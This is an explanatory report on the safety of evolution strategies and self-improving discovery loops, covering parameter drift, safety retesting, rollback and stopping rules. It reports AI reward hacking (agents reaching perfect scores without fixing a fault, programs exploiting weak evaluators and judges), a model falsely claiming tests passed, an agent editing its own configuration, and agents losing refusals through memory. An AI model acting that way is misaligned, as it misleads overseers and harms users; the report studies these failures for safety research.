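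The ES model had nearly stopped improving on Countdown after about 200 iterations, but its HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended roughly 10% below its best level. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, the ES model's parameters had moved about 1,000 times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's. ES had changed nearly all of the parameters, while GRPO had left about 95% of them practically unchanged.

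Abdi and colleagues also disagree with Qiu and colleagues about which method learns better. Qiu and colleagues found ES ahead on Countdown in all seven models tested. Abdi and colleagues found GRPO slightly ahead on most tasks and far ahead on Countdown with a small Llama model, which scored 37.6% with GRPO and 15.2% with ES. Abdi and colleagues suggest that differences in the GRPO software, settings or evaluation may explain the conflict. Their evidence on forgetting comes from only one model and one previously learned ability, so it needed checking on a wider set of tasks.

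Hoy and colleagues did this a few months later. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on four tasks in a row: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and yes-or-no questions about a text. They switched off GRPO's KL penalty, so neither method had a term keeping the model near its starting point. When they trained on each task separately, the two methods did about equally well, although ES used 3.7 times as much computation. Countdown accuracy rose from 20.5% to 75.1% with ES and 74.5% with GRPO. GRPO did better on chemistry, and ES did better on mathematics.

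To measure side effects, they compared how much each stage of training changed behaviour on the other three tasks with how much it changed behaviour on the task being trained. The average change on an unrelated task was 0.533 times as large as the intended change under ES, and 0.228 times as large under GRPO.

Those averages come from three random seeds, with standard deviations of 0.407 and 0.108, so the size of the gap is very uncertain. GRPO also had large side effects in some runs. Training on chemistry typically changed the model's answers to the reading questions by about 0.04 nats, but by 4.4 nats in one seed.

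The side effects of ES were mixed. Over the four stages, the ES model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8%, while the GRPO model's rose slightly. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the ES model gained 2.2 points and the GRPO model lost 1.3. The ES model also got better at chemistry before it had trained on any. But with 300 iterations per task instead of 100, ES models lost much of what they had learned in earlier stages.

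These results are compatible with the low KL divergence that Qiu and colleagues found, because the two groups measured different things. Qiu and colleagues tested brevity on short questions much like the training prompts. Hoy and colleagues also found a lower KL divergence for ES (0.21 nats) than for GRPO (0.38 nats) on the first task they trained. The larger side effects appeared on the other tasks. A developer who tests only the behaviour being trained could therefore conclude that ES changes the model less, and miss changes in its other behaviour.

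### Why most of the movement is random

Hoy and colleagues have a simple explanation for the large changes in parameters. Imagine that the reward contains no useful information, and some variants score higher than others by luck alone. ES would still convert the rewards into standard scores and update the model. The squared standard scores average 1, so when the algorithm averages N noise vectors weighted by those scores, each parameter gets a random push with variance 1/N. The step size α turns this into α²/N. With d parameters and T independent steps, the variances add up to

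average of ‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α² · d · T / N

where ‖θ_T − θ₀‖ is the distance between the final and original parameters. This is a random walk, like that of someone who chooses a new direction at random before every step.

For their first task, α was 0.00075, d about 4 billion, T 100 and N 30. The squared distance should then be 0.00075² × 4,000,000,000 × 100 / 30 = 7,500, which gives a distance of about 86.6. Hoy and colleagues measured 87.28. The formula works just as well for the later tasks, each of which added another 100 steps:

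| After training on | Distance predicted by the formula | Distance measured, ES | Distance measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| Reading questions | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

ES moved the model 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. The formula that predicts this movement doesn't depend on the task, whether Countdown or chemistry, or on the reward, so almost all of the movement was unrelated to the tasks. In longer runs on two models, the growth in squared distance was within 4% of the formula's prediction.

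A model can learn through ES even when each update is almost entirely random. In the simplest case that Hoy and colleagues analyse, the reward rises steadily in one direction. With their settings, each iteration of ES moves the model by an average of at most 0.00075 in that direction and by about 8.7 in random ones. The useful steps all point the same way, so after 100 iterations they add up to as much as 0.075. The random steps partly cancel out and are spread over 4 billion parameters, so a typical parameter shifts by only about 0.0014 over that time, and most of these shifts barely affect the task.

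*Hyper-ES* (2026) supports this account with a separate mathematical argument. In a model with billions of parameters, nearly every random change lies at almost a right angle to the direction that would improve performance, and the irrelevant parts of the updates accumulate. The paper's solution is to search only within a small set of promising directions.

The random walk, whose equivalent in living things is genetic drift, matters for safety because selection acts only on differences that affect the score. A reward for solving arithmetic puzzles doesn't measure whether the model still refuses to help build a weapon, so nothing in basic ES protects that refusal. GRPO's reward doesn't measure it either, but the gradient is zero in any direction that doesn't affect the reward. Idealised gradient training therefore doesn't move the model in those directions, while ES moves it randomly.

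The harm an update does depends on its direction as well as its distance. When Hoy and colleagues moved a model equal distances in the GRPO direction, the ES direction and random directions, the GRPO direction damaged general abilities fastest. GRPO raised the model's Countdown score by more than 50 points while moving it a distance of only 1, so a short move can change behaviour a great deal, presumably for the worse as well as for the better. ES also follows the reward, so it might well teach a model to cheat as Hacker-Opus did, while adding random drift.

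### Does drift have to cause forgetting?

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026) challenge the link between drift and forgetting in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*. They argue that models often recover older abilities as ES training continues, and that reinforcement learning can cause similar losses. They prefer to call the effect "performance drift". Several of them, including Hayes, also worked with Qiu on the original ES experiments.

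*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes forgetting to overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of a small set of examples. With suitable training settings, models largely kept their other abilities even though their parameters moved far. This is a serious objection to Abdi and colleagues, who had shown that parameter drift and forgetting occurred together but not that one caused the other. Abdi and colleagues trained on only 200 examples per task, as did Hoy and colleagues.

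So large drift doesn't always cause forgetting. It still leaves unrewarded behaviour without much protection, and Schweighofer and colleagues have proposed a way to add some. Their method, anchored weight decay, pulls the model back towards its starting point at every step:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + αĝₜ − αλ(θₜ − θ_base)

Here ĝₜ is the usual ES update direction, θ_base is the original model, and λ sets the strength of the pull toward it. The pull grows with distance, so random movement can't accumulate indefinitely. If the reward pushes steadily in one direction, the model can still move that way until the push and the pull balance.

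### A test of safety behaviour

The most direct evidence on safety comes from Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. They studied VibeThinker-3B, a small open model that its developers had trained to reason better. The model gave unsafe responses to 15.4% of harmful requests, compared with 10.5% for the Qwen model it was based on. Latif and colleagues tried to make it safer with GRPO, plain ES and ES with anchored weight decay.

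All three methods used a Claude model as the judge and the same reward, which favoured refusing harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. During training, the model also received an instruction to consider safety before answering. The researchers removed this instruction for the final test because people who download an open model may not use it. They then collected eight responses to each of 200 harmful requests.

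| Version of VibeThinker-3B | Unsafe responses | Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 15.4% | 93.0% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | 88.0% |
| Plain ES | 13.8% | 91.5% |
| Anchored ES | 9.9% | 92.5% |

Anchored ES did best, but the table doesn't show that selection is safer than gradient training. The GRPO run used 1,000 training prompts and generated 19,200 responses, while the ES runs used only 30 prompts and anchored ES generated 90,000 responses. Latif and colleagues also trained each version only once. The small improvement from plain ES could easily be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval ranges from a 3.9-point fall to a 0.4-point rise.

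The comparison between the two versions of ES is more informative because they used the same prompts and differed only in the anchor. The anchor reduced unsafe responses by 3.8 points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 6.1. That would be expected if random drift had been undoing some of the safety training, but the experiment doesn't establish the cause. The result also calls for caution because the same Claude model judged both the training and the test, and the researchers had checked earlier exploratory runs on the same 200 requests.

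Latif and colleagues rewarded safe behaviour directly. They didn't test what ES does to safety when the reward is for something else, such as mathematics, which is the main worry about drift. Qiu and colleagues' claim about guardrails therefore remains untested.

Gradient pipelines can lose safe behaviour. Latif and colleagues also tested 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, an openly documented model family, on a set of harmful requests called SORRY-Bench. The pretrained model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. In the branch that became an ordinary assistant, supervised fine-tuning cut this rate to 3.0%. Preference tuning then raised it, and the final model, after reinforcement learning, had a rate of 3.9%. The branch trained to write out long reasoning ended at 7.6%. One experimental version, which skipped the other stages and went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning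 on general tasks, reached 55.7%, above the pretrained model's rate.

These versions differed in their data and objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of any one method. The results do show that small, targeted updates don't guarantee safety, and that developers have to repeat safety tests after every stage.

### How far the results apply to outer loops

In all these studies, researchers chose a reward and used it to fine-tune a small model pretrained on human text. ES was used as the reinforcement learning stage of a pipeline, not as an outer loop. The researchers measured accuracy, changes in behaviour and unsafe answers, which are only indirect evidence about a model's goals.

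The argument about drift probably applies more widely than the other findings, because it depends only on random variation and a score that most of the variation doesn't affect. If an outer loop randomly altered a learner's design and scored it on a set of games, any feature that made no difference in those games could drift, including the learner's behavior in situations unlike them. The exact formula wouldn't apply to a search with different rules for mutation and survival, or to the learning rule that Oh and colleagues discovered, because their outer loop followed a gradient.

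Anchoring would be harder to transfer to agents evolved from scratch. It keeps a model close to a starting point that people already trust to some degree, and these agents don't have one. The designer would instead have to include the desired behaviour in the selection criterion or train it in afterwards.

The resistance to cheating may not transfer well either, because ES gets it by averaging over many variants. An evolutionary algorithm that copies its highest scorer has less protection, since a single variant that happens to find a cheat can score highest.

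A better test would be to train the same model separately with ES and GRPO in environments known to be easy to cheat, using equal data and compute and many random seeds, and then look for misbehaviour in unrelated situations. Researchers could start by adding ES to the code that Golechha and colleagues released.

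## Sudden capability jumps, unreadable designs and repeated safety testing

Safety experiments help only if researchers can run them before a dangerous system does harm, and Clune's largest worry about his own proposal was that researchers might not be able to do this.

### Could a powerful system arrive without warning?

Clune describes an AI-GA as an attempt to start a runaway process that ends in something smarter than its makers. Such a process might need several components at once, so researchers whose search had achieved little could add the last missing one and set off open-ended progress without using more compute. The first person to find the right combination might realise it only afterwards. Clune compares this to the science-fiction scientist who starts an experiment, goes to sleep and wakes to find it has created sentient life. He thought this far less conceivable on the manual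 path, because no amount of compute spent on recognising images, playing Go or generating text would suddenly have that result.

He considered such an event unlikely any time soon and expected signs of much progress first. But he also thought a large jump could come when nobody believed an AI-GA was in sight. He argued that such a jump is possible but gave no probability for it.

Artificial life offers a small-scale example of a jump. In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a digital "soup" with 131,072 short random programs. In each round, the software joined the programs in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could overwrite itself, and split the result in two. It did not score the programs. In 40% of 1,000 runs with identical settings, self-copying programs took over the soup within 16,000 rounds. Some runs changed almost immediately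 and others after thousands of rounds. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (2026) reports that when programs that solved a mathematical task were allowed to interact more often, self-copying and problem-solving consistently emerged together.

One programming language in the 2024 experiments fits Clune's idea of a missing component especially well. No self-copying program appeared in it after billions of executions, but when the researchers added a handwritten one, its copies often took over quickly. Still, copying a few bytes is much simpler than general intelligence, which may need so many parts that partial successes would show up first. The researchers could also measure how often the jump happened by repeating the experiment 1,000 times, which nobody could do with a search large enough to produce general AI.

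Clune's contrast with the manual path now looks overstated, because language models' abilities also seem to jump. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. For example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

Some of these jumps may come from how researchers score models, an objection by Schaeffer and colleagues that *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Suppose a model has to produce a ten-digit answer. If its chance of getting each digit right rises from 80% to 90% and then to 99%, its chance of getting the whole answer right rises from 11% to 35% and then to 90%. The improvement looks sudden to a tester who counts only perfect answers, but steady to one who counts correct digits. The jump could still be dangerous, since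 a cyberattack may also work only if every step succeeds, but developers could predict it by measuring success at each step.

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) shows that this kind of warning can work in small models. Its forecasting rule predicted when an ability would appear in individual training runs, and the ability appeared within the predicted range in 10 of 10 runs in one blind test and 9 of 10 in another. But the forecasters had to know which ability to look for and which internal mechanism comes before it. In one artificial language, where that mechanism was useful for another reason, the simplest version of the warning sign gave a false alarm in all ten runs in which the ability could not develop.

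An open-ended search is meant to produce abilities that nobody has named, so forecasters wouldn't know which mechanism to look for. This disadvantage doesn't apply to every outer loop. Oh and colleagues, who searched for a learning rule, could plot their agents' game scores as the search went on, much as a company plots a language model's prediction error. How worrying a jump would be also depends on how much compute it needs, because that limits who could cause one.

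### Would anyone understand the result?

Clune also argued that building AI piece by piece is probably safer, because engineers who design each module know more about what it is learning and why. An AI-GA would more likely produce one very large black box. But he conceded that neural networks in 2019 were already very hard to understand, although they were tiny compared with what general AI would probably need. Larger ones might be so inscrutable on either path that any extra opacity from an AI-GA would make no difference. He thought people might eventually understand these systems, but that safety depends most on what they understand around the time very powerful AI first appears.

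The concession has held up better than the claim. The pipeline behind Olmo 3 has separate stages that engineers understand quite well, but every stage adjusts the same 32 billion parameters. Engineers don't build separate modules for honesty and arithmetic. Some outer loops, however, produce readable results. For example, a programmer can inspect the source code of the agents in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, although the foundation model they rely on remains opaque.

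Clune later helped produce evidence against his claim. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) examined networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked as parents for the next generation. Each picture came from a small network that took a pixel's position and returned its colour. An evolutionary algorithm altered both the wiring and the connection strengths. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers used gradient descent to train a second network, with an equivalent architecture, to draw the same skull.

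The two pictures looked identical, but the networks worked very differently. The evolved network represented the skull's left-right symmetry in its early layers and had separate neurons for features such as the eyes and mouth. Changing a single connection could open the mouth or make the skull wink. The network trained by gradient descent was a patchwork in which similar changes produced meaningless distortions.

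This is a toy case, and people did the selecting, using their visual judgment. Kumar and colleagues also doubt that gradients themselves cause the tangles. They expect evolutionary algorithms to produce similar ones when pursuing a single fixed target, and think that a more open-ended use of gradients might avoid them. The result shows that evolution doesn't have to make a network harder to read, but not that large evolved systems would be readable.

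Unfamiliar designs are a better reason to expect trouble. Researchers who learn to interpret one language model can try the same methods on the next, which usually has a similar architecture. If a search keeps producing new architectures and learning rules, researchers may have to start again with each one, and the search may produce new designs faster than they can understand them.

### Why one safety test may not be enough

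Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness by how well an observer can predict what a system produces, and they require its output to be both novel and learnable. Their example is a research student who reads another laboratory's papers in order. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 10 papers her expected error is 4 in predicting paper 20 and 7 in predicting paper 30. In the earlier notation, ℓ(10, 30) > ℓ(10, 20), so the later paper is more novel. If she reads as far as paper 20, her expected error for paper 30 falls to 5. Then ℓ(20, 30) < ℓ(10, 30), so the work is learnable. The laboratory is open-ended for her if, however far she has read, there is always a still less predictable paper to come, and reading more always improves her predictions.

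Real systems meet this definition only for a while. AdA, an agent that Google DeepMind trained on a space of 25 billion possible tasks, began to run out of novelty after about a month. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on who is observing it. If its products become too complicated for people to follow, it stops being open-ended for them, because seeing more examples no longer helps them understand new ones. A system that stopped being open-ended in this way would be harder to oversee, so it wouldn't be safer.

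Sheth and colleagues use the same framework to argue that a safety test has a limited life. Let M_t be everything an observer has learned from a system's first t outputs, and let h(A) be the harm that output A would do. The estimated risk is

R_t(A) = E[h(A) | M_t]

where E means the expected value, or average over the possibilities. An output passes if its risk is at most some threshold ε. Certification fails if one later output passes but another, further in the future, doesn't:

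R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε and R_t(A_t*) > ε, for some t < t′ < t*

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent keeps rewriting itself. A version that leaks customers' data does 100 units of harm, other versions do none, and the threshold is 1.

| Versions seen so far | Version being judged | Estimated chance of a leak | Estimated risk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.5% | 0.5 | Passes |
| 1,000 | 5,000 | 3% | 3 | Fails |
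| 4,999 | 5,000 | 0.4% | 0.4 | Passes |

The first two rows show a failure of certification in Sheth and colleagues' sense. The testers can approve the next version but not one 4,000 versions later, since it may have tools they have never seen. In the last row, they have watched the system develop and can now approve version 5,000. Different observations might have raised their estimate to 6% instead, and they would have had to stop the system.

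The formula is less alarming than it may look, because both estimates are made at the same time, so the testers already know that their approval shouldn't extend to version 5,000. It would be worse if they had estimated a 0.5% chance for that version too and were badly wrong. The formula doesn't cover that case, because it compares estimates with a threshold and not with the harm that actually occurs.

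Novel outputs are also not necessarily harmful. A Go program may keep finding moves that astonish experts, but those moves can't leak anyone's data. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone. An unpredictable system becomes dangerous when some of its possible outputs could do damage, so its access to networks, money or laboratories matters as much as its creativity.

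Finally, the condition is met if a failure exists anywhere in the future, however rare failures are. If each new version independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being dangerous, there is a 39% chance of at least one dangerous version in 5,000. If each version's chance is 1 in 10 million, the overall chance falls to 0.05%. Both searches could satisfy the condition. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked an agent's safety over a long period of change, and researchers have only recently begun to measure how it declines.

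### Frozen models, changing systems and agents with memory

A company that tests a language model and then releases it unchanged can be sure that users get the model it tested, but the model may still meet situations that the tests didn't cover. The Claude models that entered outside systems weren't rewriting themselves, but they were running in conditions that their testers hadn't intended. When a system keeps changing, testers have to account for changes in the system as well as new situations.

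Many agents built from ordinary pipeline models fall in between, because the model stays the same while its memory grows. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant at a medical practice. It stores notes about one patient with diabetes, and months later uses them in a reply to another patient. This happens without an attack or an error in any single step of storing the notes.

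Measuring this effect takes some care. When the researchers ran an email agent through 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, the total number of violations rose whether or not the agent had memory, because the messages became more sensitive as Enron approached collapse. The researchers therefore saved copies of an agent's memory at different stages and tested the agent with each copy on the same requests. They attributed unsafe behavior to memory only if the agent behaved safely without it and they could trace the unsafe content to something in the memory.

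Across eight memory designs, violations caused by memory tended to increase as harmless interactions accumulated. The requests in the main set had already caused trouble in a pilot study, so these rates don't show how often ordinary users would see a violation. A random set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. A test of a new assistant with an empty memory would have missed most of this. The difference between the two routes is therefore one of degree, and pipeline developers who give their models lasting memories also need to retest them.

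### What retesting, rollback and stopping can restore

Repeated testing updates old estimates, but it helps only if the results determine what runs next. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check for permission before acting. The models were often asked to make the programs run more efficiently. One shortcut, which passed every initial test, was to save the result of a permission check and reuse it until the user's access token changed.

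The researchers then changed the rules so that permission also depended on something the earlier tests had never included, such as a grant that someone else could withdraw without altering the token. Of 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited, 22 were now unsafe. All the original, unedited programs were still correct. The edited programs had become unsafe without any further change to their code, so even a frozen system that passed its tests can become unsafe when conditions change.

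In 48 further searches, the software stored each program in an archive with its test score. When it relied on old scores, it kept choosing unsafe programs in 22 searches, although each of those archives contained a correct program. When it retested the archived programs and updated their scores, it chose none that failed the same tests. On new combinations of events, 3 of the 48 programs chosen after retesting were still unsafe, compared with 25 of the 48 chosen using old scores.

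Rejecting bad candidates wasn't enough either, because in 14 cases the current program and both proposed replacements all failed. Keeping the current program left an unsafe program running every time, while going back to the original restored safety every time. If no saved program passes, the remaining safe choice is to pause. With full testing, or with rollback to a program that passed current tests, the search still produced final programs that cost over 43% less to run than the originals, not counting the cost of the tests.

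However, the conditions were favourable because each search began with a correct program and the researchers had an exact definition of an unauthorised action. Agents evolved from scratch have no trusted ancestor to go back to, and nobody can define dangerous behaviour in general as exactly. Selection tests can also be poor guides to later behaviour. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026), their results agreed with results on unseen tasks only about 56% of the time. Safeguards in that study cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but the share of missed improvements rose from zero to 16.5%.

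The more versions a search tests, the more likely it is that an unsafe one will pass. If each unsafe version has a 1% chance of passing and the search proposes 100 of them, there is a 63% chance that at least one passes. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) addresses this by setting a fixed error budget for the whole series of tests, and every change to the agent has to pass within that budget. This approach makes the search much narrower, because the base model stays frozen and the tests can only select among behaviours it can already produce.

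Saved versions help show when a problem began, but restoring one can't undo everything that happened since. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) points out that rollback covers only the effects its designers made recoverable, so agents also need limits on what they may do and spend. For example, restoring an earlier Claude wouldn't have removed Mythos 5's malicious package from the systems that had installed it.

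Stopping rules depend on how soon someone notices a change. In the digital soup, an established self-copying program typically took over at least half the programs in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. If the copies doubled each round, the takeover would take about 17 rounds, so someone who checked every 1,000 rounds would learn of it only afterwards. Sheth and colleagues cite a report of a slower failure, in which an agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour two weeks later.

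A search can avoid some of this by pausing for tests after a set amount of change instead of a set amount of time. Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting how much each output may differ from the last, which would keep new versions closer to ones that people have already examined. It would also slow the search and rule out some of its more original results. Because a small change to a program can have a large effect, as the one saved permission check did, the limit would have to cover changes in behaviour as well as in code.

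## What goes wrong in discovery loops driven by foundation models

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen et al., 2026) describes how older self-improving programs had to search a vast range of low-level code or neural network weights. A foundation model makes the search far smaller because it can read an agent's code, suggest why the agent failed and propose a sensible fix. A discovery loop can therefore get results from as few as 80 attempts. It also puts a capable model with real tools inside an outer loop, so it is a good place to look for harm caused by the looping itself.

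### One loop in detail

The Darwin Gödel Machine is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues replaced them with tests. In each iteration, a parent agent from the archive adds one feature to its own code, producing a new agent that attempts 10 coding tasks. If it does well enough, it gets 50 more, and on SWE-bench the best agents get another 140. A working agent joins the archive even if it scored worse than its parent.

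The rule for choosing parents favors agents with high scores and agents with few working children. In a simplified version, an agent's weight is its score divided by one more than its number of working children. An agent that scored 50% and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scored 30% and has none has a weight of 0.30, so the weaker agent is three times as likely to become the next parent. This helps the search get past temporary drops in score. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, scores twice fell from parent to child before rising again.

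Only the agent's code evolved, including its prompts, its tools and the order of its steps, while the foundation model and the evaluator stayed fixed. One new agent could replace a specific piece of text in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Others made several attempts at a task and used a second model to choose the best.

The loop raised scores from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several languages. The improvements also carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model the search had never used. With that model, the evolved agent solved 59.5% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original agent. These were modest models by today's standards, but the comparison shows that better tooling alone can make the same model much more capable, which a safety test of the model by itself would miss.

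In the original system, people wrote the instructions each parent followed to turn its logs into a proposal. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made this step part of the code that agents can rewrite. Across five runs, the median score on Polyglot rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the original system's. The new system also worked outside coding, where the original mostly failed unless people customised it. After evolving on two other tasks, its improvement procedure ran for 50 iterations to build agents that grade olympiad mathematics, and accuracy rose from zero to 63%. Part of that gain came from learning to give answers in the required format. Almost all of the gain remained when the researchers transferred only the improvement procedure, without the old task-solving code.

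If a good way of making improvements can carry over to a new task, a bad one presumably can too. For example, a procedure that had learned to exploit flaws in one scorer might look for them in the next. However, the hyperagents couldn't change how the loop scored them, and in the main experiments they couldn't change how it chose parents. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say that keeping these parts fixed makes the experiments safer but limits self-modification, and they want to relax these restrictions in future work.

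### A perfect score for an unsolved problem

Zhang and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents in sandboxes with time limits and found no malicious behaviour. They did find objective hacking, their term for reward hacking by an evolving agent.

The researchers used the loop to try to fix a fault in the foundation model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes pretended to have used a tool when it had a very long history to read. For example, it might report that a set of tests had all passed when it had not run any. The researchers ran the loop for 150 iterations and used three SWE-bench tasks to score each new agent from 0 to 2 on how well it prevented this.

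One agent scored 1.67 by reducing the problem, while another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications without solving it. During this run, the agents couldn't see the functions that checked their work. Zhang and colleagues found that objective hacking was more frequent when the agents could see these functions, so hiding them reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it.

This is one case, on three tasks, and the cheat did no damage. But it shows how a loop can go wrong even if the foundation model has no bad intent, because selection by score ranks the cheat above the real repair and makes it more likely to be chosen as a parent. The archive stored every change, so the researchers could trace the perfect score to a single modification, though someone had to look for it.

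### Why evolving programs is a narrower risk

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that mathematicians have used to search for new constructions, runs a similar loop. Gemini models propose changes to a program, and the better-scoring versions go into the prompts for later proposals. The search produces a program that solves the stated problem, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine produces an agent that can take on new problems.

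That difference removes several ways of going wrong. A scheduling rule has no memory of its users, doesn't make plans and can't decide to download a tool. The Gemini models that write the proposals also stay fixed, so a bad program can mislead them as an example but can't change how they work. By contrast, in the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that behaves badly edits the next agent. Engineers can also often read and check a program before they use it. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), people can read and debug the rule the system found for scheduling work in Google's data centres, and a proposed change to a chip circuit had to pass formal checks that the circuit still computed the right answers.

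The boundary between narrow programs and agents isn't perfectly sharp. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* includes experiments in which AlphaEvolve wrote programs that could call language models, and such a program starts to resemble an agent. A narrow program can also do harm if it runs something important and fails in a case the evaluator didn't test.

Google has used AlphaEvolve on its own AI development. Its scheduling rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. A faster method for one matrix calculation sped up that part of Gemini's training by 23% and cut total training time by 1%, so the loop helped train the models that drive it. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) adds that the company now regularly uses the system to optimise its next generation of AI chips, and mentions work on safety measures for frontier models. None of these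 programs is a dangerous AI, but they affect total danger by making AI development somewhat faster and cheaper, whichever route it takes.

### How selection spreads a cheat

Discovery loops that evolve programs also exploit loopholes in their evaluators, as the mathematicians using AlphaEvolve found. For example, if a function has to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, a program can score well with a function that dips below zero between them. Some of AlphaEvolve's programs also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models used in the scoring.

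*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes two such failures in OpenEvolve, an open-source loop of the same kind. The loop searched for rules that decide which parts of its stored context a language model can discard to save memory. The evaluator didn't check that a program had stayed within its memory limit. In a longer run, the search found its best legitimate program by iteration 1,073 but later dropped it. The researchers went back to that program after rejecting one from iteration 1,264 that cheated. A cheating program can therefore displace a legitimate one as well as produce a false result.

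A wider audit suggests that weak evaluators are common. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) examined five tasks and found that the evaluators for three of them accepted programs that skipped most of the work. In the worst run on a transaction-scheduling task, the 69 highest-ranked distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the same score as those programs.

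A little arithmetic shows how a rare cheat can become so common. Suppose that each program passes its approach on to its offspring, and that a cheat is r times as likely as an honest program to become a parent. After t generations,

odds of a cheat = starting odds × rᵗ

A discovery loop can fill up with cheating programs even if its foundation model rarely proposes them. If one program in 1,000 cheats at the start and cheating programs reproduce twice as often as the others, the odds that a program cheats after 10 generations are 1/999 × 2¹⁰, or about 1 to 1, so about half the population cheats. Real loops differ from this simple calculation in many ways. For instance, the Darwin Gödel Machine's preference for agents with few children should slow the spread.

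The cheat still comes from the foundation model and the evaluator. On one task in the audit, the top-scoring program from each of the three methods compared was a cheat. The audit also found that looping often added little. With equal spending on the model, evolutionary search beat independent sampling, which asks for many separate programs and keeps the best, by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It won by 23–28% in the other three, all on a geometry problem where good programs could keep getting better. On tasks like the first 12, a developer could drop the loop with little loss in performance and avoid building new programs from cheats.

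If a loop is worth running, the developer can check programs before they reproduce. Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026), has a separate agent read the code of each candidate that passes evaluation and judge whether it really solves the problem. Candidates that fail this inspection can't become parents. In the formula, this sets r to zero for every cheat the agent catches but leaves r unchanged for the rest. AlphaEvolve's programs exploited cheap models, which suggests that a search can also learn to fool a model acting as judge.

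Safety researchers have run into the same problem. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The search led to unintended reward hacking, and the evolved probes improved on the starting design less in final tests than they had during the search.

### When agents change themselves

An agent can also become less safe without cheating. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for unintended, harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself, with no attacker involved. They tested whether it arises through changes to the agent's model, memory, tools or workflow. Only the workflow experiment used a full outer loop that compared many candidates. The others mostly followed a single agent as it accumulated changes.

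Shao and colleagues examined three systems that train on tasks they create themselves, and all three became less safe overall. Absolute-Zero, which sets itself coding problems, used Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. AgentGen used a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, and SEAgent, which operates a computer, used the 7-billion-parameter UI-TARS. Tests every 10 steps of a 200-step run showed that Absolute-Zero's safety declined gradually, even though the data it wrote contained nothing explicitly harmful. SEAgent stopped refusing some harmful instructions and began to click on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

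This looks like the forgetting that researchers found when they fine-tuned models on puzzles. The Absolute-Zero results need careful interpretation because those models started from base versions that hadn't been trained as assistants, so they had less safe behaviour to lose than a finished assistant would.

The strategies an agent saves in memory can make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. SE-Agent, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through SWE-bench problems for three rounds and wrote down strategies it found useful. Researchers then put those strategies in its prompt and tested it on RedCode-Gen, a benchmark of requests for malicious code. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases, it neither refused nor succeeded. The model's parameters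 did not change, so its safety training was still there but had less effect.

Another experiment tested whether agents would learn harmful behavior from positive feedback. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of past actions and how users had rated them. In one case, users had rated a medical agent's reassuring replies highly, and the agent then told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, often repeated whatever had earned high ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. None of the models did this without the record.

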